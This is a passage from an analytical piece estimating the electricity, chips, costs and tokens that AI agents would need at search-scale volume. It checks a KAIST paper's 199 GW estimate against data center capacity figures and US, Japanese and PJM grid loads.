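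The 41 Wh in the third row is the median for Couch's Claude Code sessions, not the 41.53 Wh that KAIST measured for Reflexion on the 8B model. At Couch's 8 Wh per message, search-scale volume would need 4.6 GW instead of 23 GW. But 41 Wh is close to the middle value of 50 Wh for agent requests, which gives 29 GW, so the row is still a fair estimate if every request goes to an agent with moderate energy use. Sessions vary too much to use as a unit. Hausfather's median session took about 600 Wh, according to the Skeptical Science article, and 13.7 billion of those a day would need 342 GW.

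The 150 Wh figure has a wide margin of error. Hausfather's range of 60 to 290 Wh gives a power demand of 34 to 166 GW if agents handle as many requests as search does.

Correcting for batching and overhead changes the last row most. It lowers 199 GW to roughly 30 to 120 GW, and the 36 GW in the middle column to between 5 and 22 GW. The KAIST figure then falls in the same range as the two rows above it.

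### Mixed traffic

The table assumes that every request uses the same energy, but in real services the energy per request varies widely. A more realistic estimate assumes that most requests use 0.56 Wh and a small share go to agents and use 150 Wh each.

| Requests per day | Agent share | Power for chat | Power for agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 billion | 2% | 0.10 GW | 0.54 GW | 0.64 GW |
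| 13.7 billion | 1% | 0.32 GW | 0.86 GW | 1.2 GW |
| 13.7 billion | 10% | 0.29 GW | 8.6 GW | 8.9 GW |
| 13.7 billion | 100% | none | 86 GW | 86 GW |

The first row is the estimate for a service of ChatGPT's current size. Applying the fleet factor to the chat requests would add only about 0.1 GW to the second and third rows.

Changing one input at a time shows which matters most. The starting point is the 8.9 GW case, in which agents handle 10% of 13.7 billion daily requests, using 150 Wh for each.

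| Input | Low value | High value | Total power | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per chat query | 0.31 Wh | 1.3 Wh | 8.7 to 9.2 GW | 1.1 |
| Requests per day | 4.3 billion | 13.7 billion | 2.8 to 8.9 GW | 3.2 |
| Energy per agent request | 8 Wh | 290 Wh | 0.7 to 17 GW | 23 |
| Agent share | 1% | 100% | 1.2 to 86 GW | 73 |

The agent share has the largest effect on the result, but only because its range extends to 100%. The highest share estimated for organizations today is about 15%. If the share ranges only from 1% to 15%, the result varies by a factor of 11, and the energy per agent request has a larger effect than the agent share.

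### A scenario with a billion users

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, starts from the number of people instead of searches. It imagines a billion people with ten AI agents each, every agent making 1,000 requests a day at 0.2 Wh per request. That is 10 trillion requests and 2 TWh a day, or an average of 83 GW. ITU compares this with world electricity use of about 80 TWh a day, to which the agents would add 2.5%.

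The total is close to the 86 GW above, but it comes from quite different assumptions. The 0.2 Wh is an estimate for one chatbot reply, so ITU's "requests" are closer to model calls than to user requests. In ITU's scenario, each person's agents would make 10,000 of these calls a day. Hausfather, a heavy user, had an agent that made about 250 calls a day, each using around 12 Wh. The scenario therefore assumes about 40 times as many calls per person, each using about a sixtieth of the energy.

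These differences nearly cancel out. ITU's scenario comes to 2 kWh per person per day, while Hausfather averaged 3 kWh. Hausfather also cites data researcher Hannah Ritchie's hypothetical heavy user, who sends an agent 24 requests a day and uses 2.4 kWh. So 83 GW is a reasonable estimate of what a billion people would need if they all used agents nearly as heavily as Hausfather does now, but we can infer little from it about ordinary users.

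With 100 agents per person, agents would use 20 TWh a day by ITU's own figures, a quarter of the world's electricity. ITU puts electricity at about 20% of all energy use, so this would be about 5% of the world's energy. These figures don't support ITU's suggestion that demand would quickly approach levels that rival the world's total energy consumption.

### How many chips the requests would occupy

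Average power doesn't depend on how long a request takes, but the number of chips does. To find it, we need the number of requests in progress at any moment, which comes from a rule in queueing theory called Little's law:

average number in progress = arrivals per second × average seconds each one takes

If 30 customers an hour enter a café and each stays for 20 minutes, the café holds 10 customers on average. This is true whether they arrive evenly or in bursts, as long as over time they leave at the same rate as they arrive.

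For Reflexion on the 70B model at search-scale volume, the calculation is:

- 13.7 billion requests a day ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 158,600 requests per second
- 158,600 × 720 seconds = 114 million requests in progress
- 114 million × 8 chips = 913 million A100s

This is an average. If the busiest hour brings 1.33 times the usual number of requests, the operator needs 1.2 billion chips.

For comparison, the Colossus supercomputer drew 1.5 kW per H100, a newer chip, with everything included. At that rate, 10 GW would run 6.7 million chips. Even 90 GW, the most that "tens of gigawatts" could reasonably mean for all AI in mid-2026, would run only 60 million. Newer chips do more work than A100s, but each would have to do the work of 15 A100s to make up the difference.

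In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) puts Google's capital spending for the year at $180 to $190 billion. Spread over 913 million chips, that is about $200 each, including each chip's share of the server and the building.

The chip count and the 199 GW come from the same test, so the count isn't independent evidence against the power figure. Each chip averaged 218 watts in that test, and 913 million chips at that average draw 199 GW. The count does show how much hardware it would take to reserve eight chips for every request.

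Batching would reduce the chips needed for the same volume of requests to between 37 and 147 million A100s, based on the 25-fold and 6.2-fold throughput gains that KAIST measured for a simpler agent. Requests would also take about twice as long, so about 240 million would be in progress at once, with 13 to 52 sharing each group of eight chips. Even 37 million is a very large number of chips, though not an absurd one if the chips are newer and faster than A100s. If only 10% of requests went to the agent, 4 to 15 million A100s would be enough.

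The smaller KAIST scenario easily passes the feasibility test. At 71.4 million requests a day, about 595,000 are in progress at once. Serving them takes 4.8 million A100s without batching and 190,000 to 770,000 with it.

### What the requests would cost

A request that uses eight chips for 720 seconds takes 1.6 chip-hours. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, so running them all through Reflexion would take 8 trillion chip-hours. Rents for an A100 vary by provider and contract, but each dollar of hourly rent adds $1.60 to the cost of a request and $8 trillion to the yearly bill.

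Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Li, 2026, *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion*). Four such quarters make $510 billion, or about 10 cents per search, even if all of Alphabet's revenue is attributed to search. The rent would have to be 6.4 cents an hour to keep the bill within that revenue.

Electricity alone would use up much of that. Ostrovsky shows average US electricity prices of roughly 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2000 and 2024, adjusted for inflation. At 15 cents, a chip drawing 218 watts costs 3.3 cents an hour to power, and the yearly electricity bill for all the chips is $261 billion. Including the rest of the data center roughly doubles the bill, which then exceeds Alphabet's total revenue. A large customer would get a lower price, but it would also have to buy the chips, which the bill doesn't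 include.

Batching makes a large difference here too:

| | No batching | 6.2 times the throughput | 25 times the throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per request at $1 per chip-hour | $1.60 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Yearly cost, all searches | $8 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $320 billion |
| Yearly cost, 10% of searches | $800 billion | $129 billion | $32 billion |

Even in the most favorable case, running this agent on every search would cost more than 60% of Alphabet's revenue at that rent, so nobody could offer it free to every search user and pay for it with advertising. At 10% of searches, with good batching, a company of Google's size could afford it, particularly if some users pay.

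AI companies already ration their more expensive services. Kim and colleagues note that OpenAI limited Plus subscribers to 25 runs every 30 days of Deep Research, an agent that can take up to half an hour per request. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that free users of Google's Gemini app have had access only to its lightest model, Flash-Lite, since October 9. Cost is the most likely explanation, but Google gave no reason for the change. Pichai said in May that many business customers were already using up their annual token budgets.

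The answer is very different for a cheaper agent. LATS on the 8B model used one chip for 381 seconds, or 0.11 chip-hours, so each request would cost 11 cents without batching.

### How many tokens the requests would use

The 86 GW result can be checked against the amount of text that AI companies process. Hausfather's prompts averaged 2.9 million tokens each, so 13.7 billion requests a day would total about 40 quadrillion tokens.

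Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products in May 2026, according to Pichai, or about 107 trillion a day. Its newest figure covers only the interfaces that developers and businesses use to access its models. Rijo reports that these handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter, or about 46 trillion a day, more than four times as many as a year earlier. These interfaces accounted for about a quarter of Google's total in May. If they still do, the total has grown to about 180 trillion a day.

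China's national totals are larger but less certain. 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, gives more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June 2026. TechNode repeats the figure in English. IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026) reports just over 175 trillion for the same month, citing CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The two figures may count different things, and they differ so much that either is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

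| Reported total | Tokens per day | Search-scale agent use as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 370 |
| Google, developer and business access, third quarter of 2026 | 46 trillion | 860 |
| China, CCTV figure, June 2026 | 500 trillion | 79 |
| China, CCID figure, June 2026 | 175 trillion | 227 |

Adding Google's total for May to the higher Chinese figure gives about 600 trillion tokens a day, and the search-scale scenario would need 65 times that. At about 1,000 tokens per call, which Hausfather gives as typical for a simple chat exchange, the ITU scenario would need 10 quadrillion tokens a day, which is also far more than anyone processes today.

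These multiples would be much smaller if Google's total excludes cache reads, which made up 96% of Hausfather's tokens. Pichai doesn't specify whether it does. If so, the fair comparison is with the other 4%, or 116,000 tokens per request, and the search-scale scenario needs 1.6 quadrillion tokens a day, 15 times Google's rate in May. Google's total grew almost sevenfold in the year to May. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of 15 in less than two years and by a factor of 370 in about three.

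The same check also applies to the estimate of current demand. At 2.9 million tokens each, 86 million agent requests a day would use 250 trillion tokens, more than twice what Google processed in May across all its products. If Google's count includes cache reads, 150 Wh is probably too high as an average for today's agent requests. At the middle value of 50 Wh, the requests would use 60 to 82 trillion tokens, which is easier to believe. The total for a service the size of ChatGPT would then fall from 0.64 to 0.28 GW.

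### How much power AI already uses

Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026. This total includes chatbots, agents, and every other kind of AI, along with the training of new models and the experiments that precede it. A believable estimate of what agents use today must be low enough to leave power for the other uses.

The 199 GW and 86 GW results therefore can't describe the present, and neither KAIST nor anyone else claims that they do. The limit is more useful for checking the middle column of the first table. At 2.5 billion requests a day, roughly ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, the uncorrected KAIST figure gives 36 GW, which could be as much as all AI used a year later, so ChatGPT's users can't have been sending all of their requests to agents like Reflexion. But KAIST's 1 GW for 71.4 million requests would be only a few percent of AI's total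 power use, as would the 0.28 to 0.64 GW estimated for current mixed traffic.

The token totals give a rough lower bound to check against. Google's total for May and the higher Chinese figure would together take 1.3 GW at Hausfather's 53 Wh per million tokens. But that rate depends on heavy use of cached text. If all the tokens were new input, they would take about 10 GW at Couch's rate of 390 Wh per million. Both results fit within tens of gigawatts and suggest that answering requests in these two large parts of the market takes single-digit gigawatts or a little more.

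Data center capacity can grow beyond present use. Ostrovsky writes that AI data centers in the United States could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if growth continues. Answering every search with an agent, at 150 Wh each, would take 86 GW of that, leaving 14 GW for training and everything else.

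## Comparing the result with announced AI data centers

OpenAI has announced a campus in Ohio whose power supply could deliver at most 10 GW. That exceeds the estimated 8.9 GW average for search-scale volume with agents handling 10% of requests, but a maximum supply above average demand doesn't show that the campus could meet peak demand. The first computers there won't start running until 2028.

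### Putting both figures in the same terms

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates that average power use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. At 70%, the rate used below, an average of 8.9 GW requires 12.7 GW of capacity.

Both figures should also cover the whole facility, but many published capacities include only IT power, the power for the computing equipment. To convert IT power to facility power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies it by about 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others. These are peak ratios, so they are higher than a yearly average PUE.

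A data center's total power can be much higher than its IT power. The developer Vantage lists 1.4 GW of IT power for a site it is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the site's total power at about 2 GW, because cooling takes a lot of power in the Texas heat.

A comparison should separate capacity that is running from capacity that is announced, permitted or under construction, because one campus can include all of these. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) describes Amazon's campus near New Carlisle as "fully operational" in October 2025. But at that point, seven of its 30 planned buildings were running, with about 398 MW of IT power according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. That was roughly a fifth of the 2.2 GW planned for the whole campus.

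### Sites already running

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of IT power for some of the largest sites. Facility power averages about 1.3 times IT power across the sites Epoch AI tracks.

| Site | Users | First capacity | Running in late 2026 | Planned | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | October 2025 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | February 2027 |
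| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | June 2025 | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | March 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | September 2025 | 824 MW | 824 MW | Complete |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | October 2025 | 676 MW | 1,022 MW | July 2028 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft and OpenAI (both likely) | October 2025 | 636 MW | 636 MW | Complete |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft and OpenAI (both likely) | April 2026 | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | May 2028 |
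| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Anthropic | Before July 2025 | 340 MW | 340 MW | Complete |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns both Colossus sites. No Google site is among Epoch AI's five largest by running capacity, so any Google site it tracks has at most 636 MW running. Google announced a $17 billion data center in Wyoming in November 2026, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026).

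The seven sites have 5.1 GW of IT power, about a third of the 15.7 GW at all 99 sites. With cooling and other overhead, the 99 sites have a capacity of 20.4 GW. The worldwide total is higher, because these figures leave out smaller data centers that are hard to find.

Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top two sites is uncertain. That order changed in late 2026. In early November, New Carlisle ranked first and Colossus 2 had 946 MW, the same figure as in the August version of Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

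Some of the capacity listed as running is inferred from construction schedules. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, said on September 10 that it had delivered 618 MW there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* also counts the last two buildings as running from November 1, based on how long an earlier building took.

The figure for Prometheus is less certain. Many of its servers are in weatherproof tents, and infrared drone video from August 31 showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six tents in one group. The gas plant next to them was running at about 69% of its rated power, which is consistent with four of the six tents being in use. From this, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimated that 471 MW was running across the site. The other 205 MW in the table depends on two gas plants having reached full operation by the end of November, as planning documents suggested they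 would.

### Sites under construction or announced

| Site | Planned capacity | What the figure covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Whole facility | Complete in late 2028 |
| Stargate, Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Whole facility | Complete in late 2028 |
| Stargate, Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Whole facility | Complete in late 2028 |
| Stargate, Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Whole facility | Complete in late 2028 |
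| Stargate, Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Whole facility | Complete in late 2028 |
| Stargate, Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Whole facility | Unknown |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 2.1 GW | IT power | 1.1 GW at the end of 2028, the rest a year later |
| OpenAI campus, Ohio | 10 GW | New energy infrastructure | First 0.8 GW in 2028, construction through 2032 |
| OpenAI campus, Georgia | 3.2 GW | Announced total | Announced in July 2026 |

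Stargate is a $500 billion program by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In April, Epoch AI found work under way at all seven US sites, but only Abilene had any capacity running. Developers expected to hand over the first buildings in Shackelford and Milam counties by the end of the year. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still listed no capacity running at the Shackelford site.

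Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* likewise shows no running capacity as of late November, although three buildings looked complete in September. Its dates depend largely on when the local utility finishes the gas plants that will power the site.

The two largest figures need more caution. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reports the 3.2 GW in Georgia. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the 10 GW in Ohio, but that figure refers to new energy infrastructure, including a $33 billion power plant, so the computers may draw much less. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own gas plant must build generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand. If the Ohio campus needs a similar margin, 10 GW of supply would support 5.9 to 7.7 GW of demand.

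OpenAI's campuses in the two tables add up to about 23 GW, counting Abilene at 1.2 GW of facility power. Abilene, the only one with confirmed running capacity, is about 5% of that. OpenAI also uses computing power in other companies' data centers, so these campuses aren't its total supply.

### How many requests a site could serve

Reversing the basic conversion gives the number of requests that a given amount of power can serve:

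requests per day = average power in watts × 24 ÷ watt-hours per request

An average of 5 GW supplies 120 GWh a day. At 150 Wh per request, that is enough for 800 million requests a day, or about 6% of search-scale volume. At KAIST's 348 Wh, it is enough for about 344 million.

ETCentric's *Meta Power Play Includes Data Centers of Up to 5 Gigawatts* reports that Meta plans sites with up to 5 GW of capacity. At 70% utilization, a 5 GW site would average 3.5 GW, enough to serve 560 million requests a day at 150 Wh each.

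Abilene is a good example of an operating site because it is complete and Epoch AI has estimated its total facility power. With 1.2 GW of capacity and 70% utilization, it would draw an average of 0.84 GW, or about 20 GWh a day.

| Power | Requests a day at 50 Wh | At 150 Wh | At 348 Wh | Share of search-scale volume at 150 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, average | 480 million | 160 million | 69 million | 1.2% |
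| 5 GW, average | 2.4 billion | 800 million | 344 million | 5.8% |
| Abilene, at 70% of capacity | 403 million | 134 million | 58 million | 1.0% |
| All 99 tracked sites, at 70% of capacity | 6.9 billion | 2.3 billion | 984 million | 17% |

Abilene could serve 115 to 154 million requests at 150 Wh each and 60% to 80% utilization. KAIST's figure of 348 Wh, corrected to between 52 and 209 Wh, gives a range of roughly 100 to 390 million.

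At search-scale volume, sending 10% of requests to agents would require about 11 sites like Abilene. Sending all of them to agents at 150 Wh each would require about 100 such sites, or six times the combined capacity of all the tracked sites. Ordinary chat replies at the same volume would need only about half of Abilene's average power, even with the fleet factor.

### Whether agents already need gigawatt sites

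Kim and colleagues present Stargate and Hyperion as the industry's response to the growing amount of computing that AI reasoning requires. They also estimate that serving 71.4 million requests a day would take 1 GW. Together, these points suggest that agents may already need gigawatt sites at today's traffic.

The amount of power is plausible, though probably somewhat too high for a single company. The corrected KAIST figure gives 0.2 to 0.9 GW of capacity for 71.4 million requests. The separate estimate of 86 million agent requests a day at a service of ChatGPT's size gives 0.26 to 0.77 GW, using 50 to 150 Wh per request. Across several companies, agents could well need more than a gigawatt in total. (Without the savings from batching, KAIST's 1 GW for GPUs alone would require about 3 GW of capacity, or more than two Abilenes.)

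But a company can spread the power for agents across different buildings or states, because one person's request doesn't depend on another's. Training needs thousands of chips to work together on one model. Ostrovsky links the growth of data centers to training, writing that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year.

The Microsoft sites fit that explanation. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that connects the Fairwater data centers so they can train new models together. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, these sites likely provide training capacity for OpenAI.

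The first gigawatt projects also started too early for existing agent traffic to be a likely reason for them, though the companies may have expected demand for agents. Builders started clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024, at Abilene that May and at Hyperion in December. Even in June 2026, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's individual users had recently tried Codex.

Deals made in 2026 give KAIST's view stronger support. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Anthropic began using part of Colossus 2 in June. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes Anthropic's search for more computing power to fast-growing demand for its models. At 70% utilization, Colossus 1 could serve about 53 million requests a day at 150 Wh each, if Anthropic used it for nothing else.

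### How much capacity serves users

AI companies also use their data centers to do research and train new models. The best recent evidence on the split is Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for research and training and half for serving users. In 2024, research and training took the larger share.

Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments use much of the rest.

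If half of Abilene served users and handled only agent requests, it could answer 67 million a day at 150 Wh each. The actual split between training and serving at any one site could be very different, since a company can train models at one site and serve users from another.

The even split also allows a rough check on OpenAI's total. The company reported 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI thinks is most likely IT power. Multiplying by 1.3 for the rest of the facility, 0.7 for utilization and one half for the share that serves users gives an average of about 0.86 GW. This is more than the 0.28 to 0.64 GW estimated for today's mix of chat and agent requests, so OpenAI probably had enough power for that traffic even before it expanded in 2026.

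At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per message, 3 billion ordinary chat messages a day would use about 43 MW, or 5% of the 0.86 GW. If his figure is right, most of the power for serving users went to other work, such as longer reasoning, images, video, agents and requests from software developers. The 0.86 GW probably excludes the computing Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers, which Epoch AI estimates at up to a quarter of OpenAI's capacity.

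Much of the world's AI computing belongs to neither category. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Google and Meta, for example, also run AI systems that recommend ads. Alongside their other work, all the tracked sites together could therefore handle far fewer agent requests than the 2.3 billion a day they could serve if they did nothing else.

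### Why planned capacity may not become demand

The IEA warns that not all planned projects will go ahead. Using satellite tracking, it found that only about one-fifth of US data center projects with plans to generate their own power from gas had started clearing land or building. Shortages of chips, gas turbines and grid connections are holding projects back, and companies increasingly depend on outside investors to fund them.

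Plans can also move from one company to another. OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but dropped the idea, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. The capacity may still get built, but adding OpenAI's original plan to Microsoft's would count it twice.

Local opposition is another obstacle. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and in November 2026 voters across the United States approved dozens of measures to limit AI infrastructure, as Deutscher reports. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same elections after campaigning for curbs on data center construction. Two days after the elections, OpenAI promised financial guarantees to protect other electricity customers if its projects are late or canceled. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover the developer's losses in Ohio if OpenAI abandons its lease and nobody else takes it.

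Projects that do go ahead often take longer than expected. Meta planned to open Prometheus as a 1 GW site in 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to reach that size until 2028. In November, Epoch AI also lowered its forecast for Hyperion, from 1,632 MW in 2028 to 1,117 MW at the end of 2028.

Even sites that are already open can have less capacity running than estimated. In mid-April, Epoch AI put Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 GW, including cooling. Five days later, Epoch AI's *Changelog* halved that to about 0.3 GW, after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was operating. It also moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

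A finished data center may still use much less power than its grid connection allows. The IEA notes that operators install servers gradually and often initially request larger connections than they need. The 70% utilization used here may therefore be too high for a new site. If Abilene averaged 50% of its capacity, it could serve 96 million agent requests a day at 150 Wh each, instead of 134 million.

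## Comparing the result with national electricity demand

If agents handled every request at search-scale volume, they would need more power than all 99 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks. Kim and colleagues describe their 199 GW figure as "almost half" of the average load on the US grid. The share is 42%, or 39% with newer figures.

### From a yearly total to an average load

Load is the power that customers draw from a grid. National statistics usually give electricity use as a total for the year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so:

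average load in GW = TWh per year × 1,000 ÷ 8,760

Dividing the yearly terawatt-hours by 8.76 to get average gigawatts gives the same result. Kim and colleagues start from 4,178 TWh, which is an average of 477 GW, and 199 GW is 42% of that.

The 4,178 TWh figure comes from a web page of the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA). It is apparently the electricity generated in a year before 2024, because EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) gives 4,309 TWh for 2024, 4,425 TWh for 2025 and a forecast of 4,539 TWh for 2026.

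EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, the page that Kim and colleagues used, now lists sales to customers of 4,058 TWh for 2025. Sales are lower than generation because power lines lose some electricity as heat and some companies use the electricity they generate themselves.

| US yardstick | Size | 199 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Average load, as KAIST calculates it | 477 GW | 42% |
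| Average generation, 2025 | 505 GW | 39% |
| Average generation, 2026 forecast | 518 GW | 38% |
| Average sales, 2025 | 463 GW | 43% |
| Peak load, July 2025 | 759 GW | 26% |
| Generating capacity, end of 2025 | 1,281 GW | 16% |

The first four rows are all averages, and the share hardly depends on which one we use. The share is much lower if we compare the agents' average draw with peak load, the highest load in any hour. Demand in the 48 contiguous states reached 759 GW on July 29, 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (2025). But data center load also peaks. If its peak is 1.24 times its average, as in the Microsoft server example, the agents would draw up to 247 GW, which would be about a third of the national peak if both peaks came in the same hour.

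Generating capacity is the most power that all plants could supply at once. US plants generated an average of 39% of their capacity in 2025, but the other 61% isn't spare. Solar panels produce nothing at night, plants have to shut down for maintenance, and the plants that operators keep for peak hours tend to run at less than 15% of capacity over the year, as EIA explains.

The ZDNet Korea headline misstates KAIST's result as 199 GWh a day and equates that amount with half a day of American electricity use. At 505 GW, the United States uses 199 GWh in 24 minutes. In KAIST's scenario, AI agents would use as much electricity each day as the country uses in about nine and a half hours.

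### Japan and a regional grid

Even a very large new demand can be a small share of US electricity use. Japan and the area served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states in and around the mid-Atlantic region, each use less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States.

OCCTO, the body that coordinates Japan's regional grids, expects the country to consume 803.4 TWh in the fiscal year that began in April 2026, with a peak of 159.6 GW, according to Shulman Advisory. Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that oversees PJM's markets, gives PJM's total load as 810.9 TWh in its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

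| Grid | Average load | Peak load | Average as a share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 505 GW | 759 GW | 67% |
| Japan, fiscal year 2026 (forecast) | 92 GW | 160 GW | 57% |
| PJM, 2025 | 93 GW | 156 GW | 59% |

The comparison also depends on the averaging period. In fiscal 2023, Japan used the most electricity in August, at 83,695 GWh (OCCTO, 2024). That is an average of 112 GW for the month, about a fifth above the yearly average expected for 2026.

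Four results from the earlier calculations cover the range from present use to KAIST's headline figure. The low case is 0.64 GW, for a service of ChatGPT's current size with 2% of requests going to agents. The middle and high cases assume search-scale volume, and come to 8.9 GW if 10% of requests go to agents and 86 GW if all of them do. All three cases assume 150 Wh per agent request. The last row is KAIST's uncorrected 199 GW.

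| Average power for agents and chat | Share of US average load | Share of Japan's | Share of PJM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 GW (low) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 8.9 GW (middle) | 1.8% | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| 86 GW (high) | 17% | 93% | 92% |
| 199 GW (KAIST) | 39% | 217% | 215% |

Kim and colleagues write that 200 GW would exceed the power budgets of many national grids. This is true of Japan, whose load peaked at 160.9 GW in fiscal 2023, and of any country with a smaller grid. Correcting that estimate for batching and overhead lowers it to between 30 and 120 GW, which is 6% to 24% of average electricity demand in the US and 33% to 131% of average demand in Japan.

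In the high case, agents would also use more power in an average week than Texas's main grid did in its busiest week of August 2026. The grid's load averaged 74.5 GW that week, Utility Dive reports. Its record hourly load, set on July 22, 2026, was 91.1 GW, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record, exceeding 91 GW* (2026).

Data center demand is steadier than total demand on the grids that supply it. OCCTO expects Japan's new and expanded data centers to use about 49 TWh in fiscal 2035, with a peak of 6.6 GW. Their average load would be 5.6 GW, or 85% of their peak, compared with 57% for the country as a whole. A data center therefore tends to make up a larger share of a grid's average load than of its peak load.

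### All data centers and web search

The IEA estimates that the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. KAIST's 199 GW is 3.6 times that average. The high case is about 1.5 times the average, the middle case is 16% of it, and the low case is just over 1%.

Data center electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity demand overall, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That increase is about 70 TWh, or 8 GW of additional average load. Meeting the middle case would therefore take slightly more than one year of growth at that pace, although agents would have to share the new capacity with every other use.

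The IEA projects that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW and around 3% of the world's electricity demand. The high case for agents would take almost four-fifths of that power, and KAIST's figure is nearly twice the IEA's projection. The projected average is only 53 GW above the 2025 level, so the high case could fit within it only if agents also replaced much of the work that data centers do now.

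The IEA's total is low compared with the forecast by Smith and colleagues, who expect American data centers alone to use 649 TWh in 2030. If both forecasts are right, data centers in the rest of the world would use only about 300 TWh. The high case looks much less extreme if Smith and colleagues are right about the United States and data center demand grows quickly in other countries too.

The IEA estimates that answering all conventional web searches with simple AI text would use less than 4 TWh a year, or an average of under 0.46 GW. KAIST's search-scale scenario comes to 1,742 TWh a year, more than 400 times as much.

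Most of the difference comes from the energy per request, which is about 1 Wh for the IEA's short text replies and 348 Wh for KAIST's agent. Sending every search to an agent like KAIST's would greatly increase national electricity demand, whereas adding a chatbot answer to every search would hardly affect it.

### The comparison with Seattle

For the lower volume of 71.4 million requests a day, Kim and colleagues compare Reflexion on the 70B model with Seattle and its surrounding area. The agent would use 24.89 GWh a day, and they cite 24.8 GWh for the Seattle area. The area's average demand is therefore 1.03 GW, and the comparison is correct. On the 8B model, the same agent would use 2.97 GWh a day, about an eighth of the Seattle figure.

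Seattle's load peaks at about 1.7 GW, according to Ostrovsky. An agent service that averages 1 GW would need 1.25 to 2 GW of data center capacity, so the supply it requires is also similar to Seattle's. Including batching and the missing overhead lowers KAIST's figure from 1 GW to between 0.15 and 0.6 GW, or 15% to 58% of Seattle's average load.

The paper's other city comparison is less convincing. Kim and colleagues liken the 68 to 124 MW that the two agents would need on the 8B model to the power draw of a mid-sized American city, but it is closer to that of a small city. Ostrovsky puts average US household use at around 29 kWh a day, or 1.2 kW. Homes account for 37% of US electricity sales, so a city with the national mix of homes, shops and factories uses about 3.2 kW per household. At that rate, 68 to 124 MW would supply a city of 21,000 to 38,000 households.

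### Strain on particular grids and neighborhoods

If a company spread agent requests over many regions, the middle case would add less than 2% to average US load. But data centers cluster, and putting the whole middle case in PJM, which is at the center of the US data center boom, would add almost 10% to the average load there.

Whether PJM could supply it depends on the hour. At the end of 2025, PJM had 184 GW of installed capacity, 92 GW more than its average load but only 28 GW more than that year's peak. In principle, even the high case would fit in an average hour, but on a hot summer evening it would require three times the remaining capacity, before any allowance for power plants that break down.

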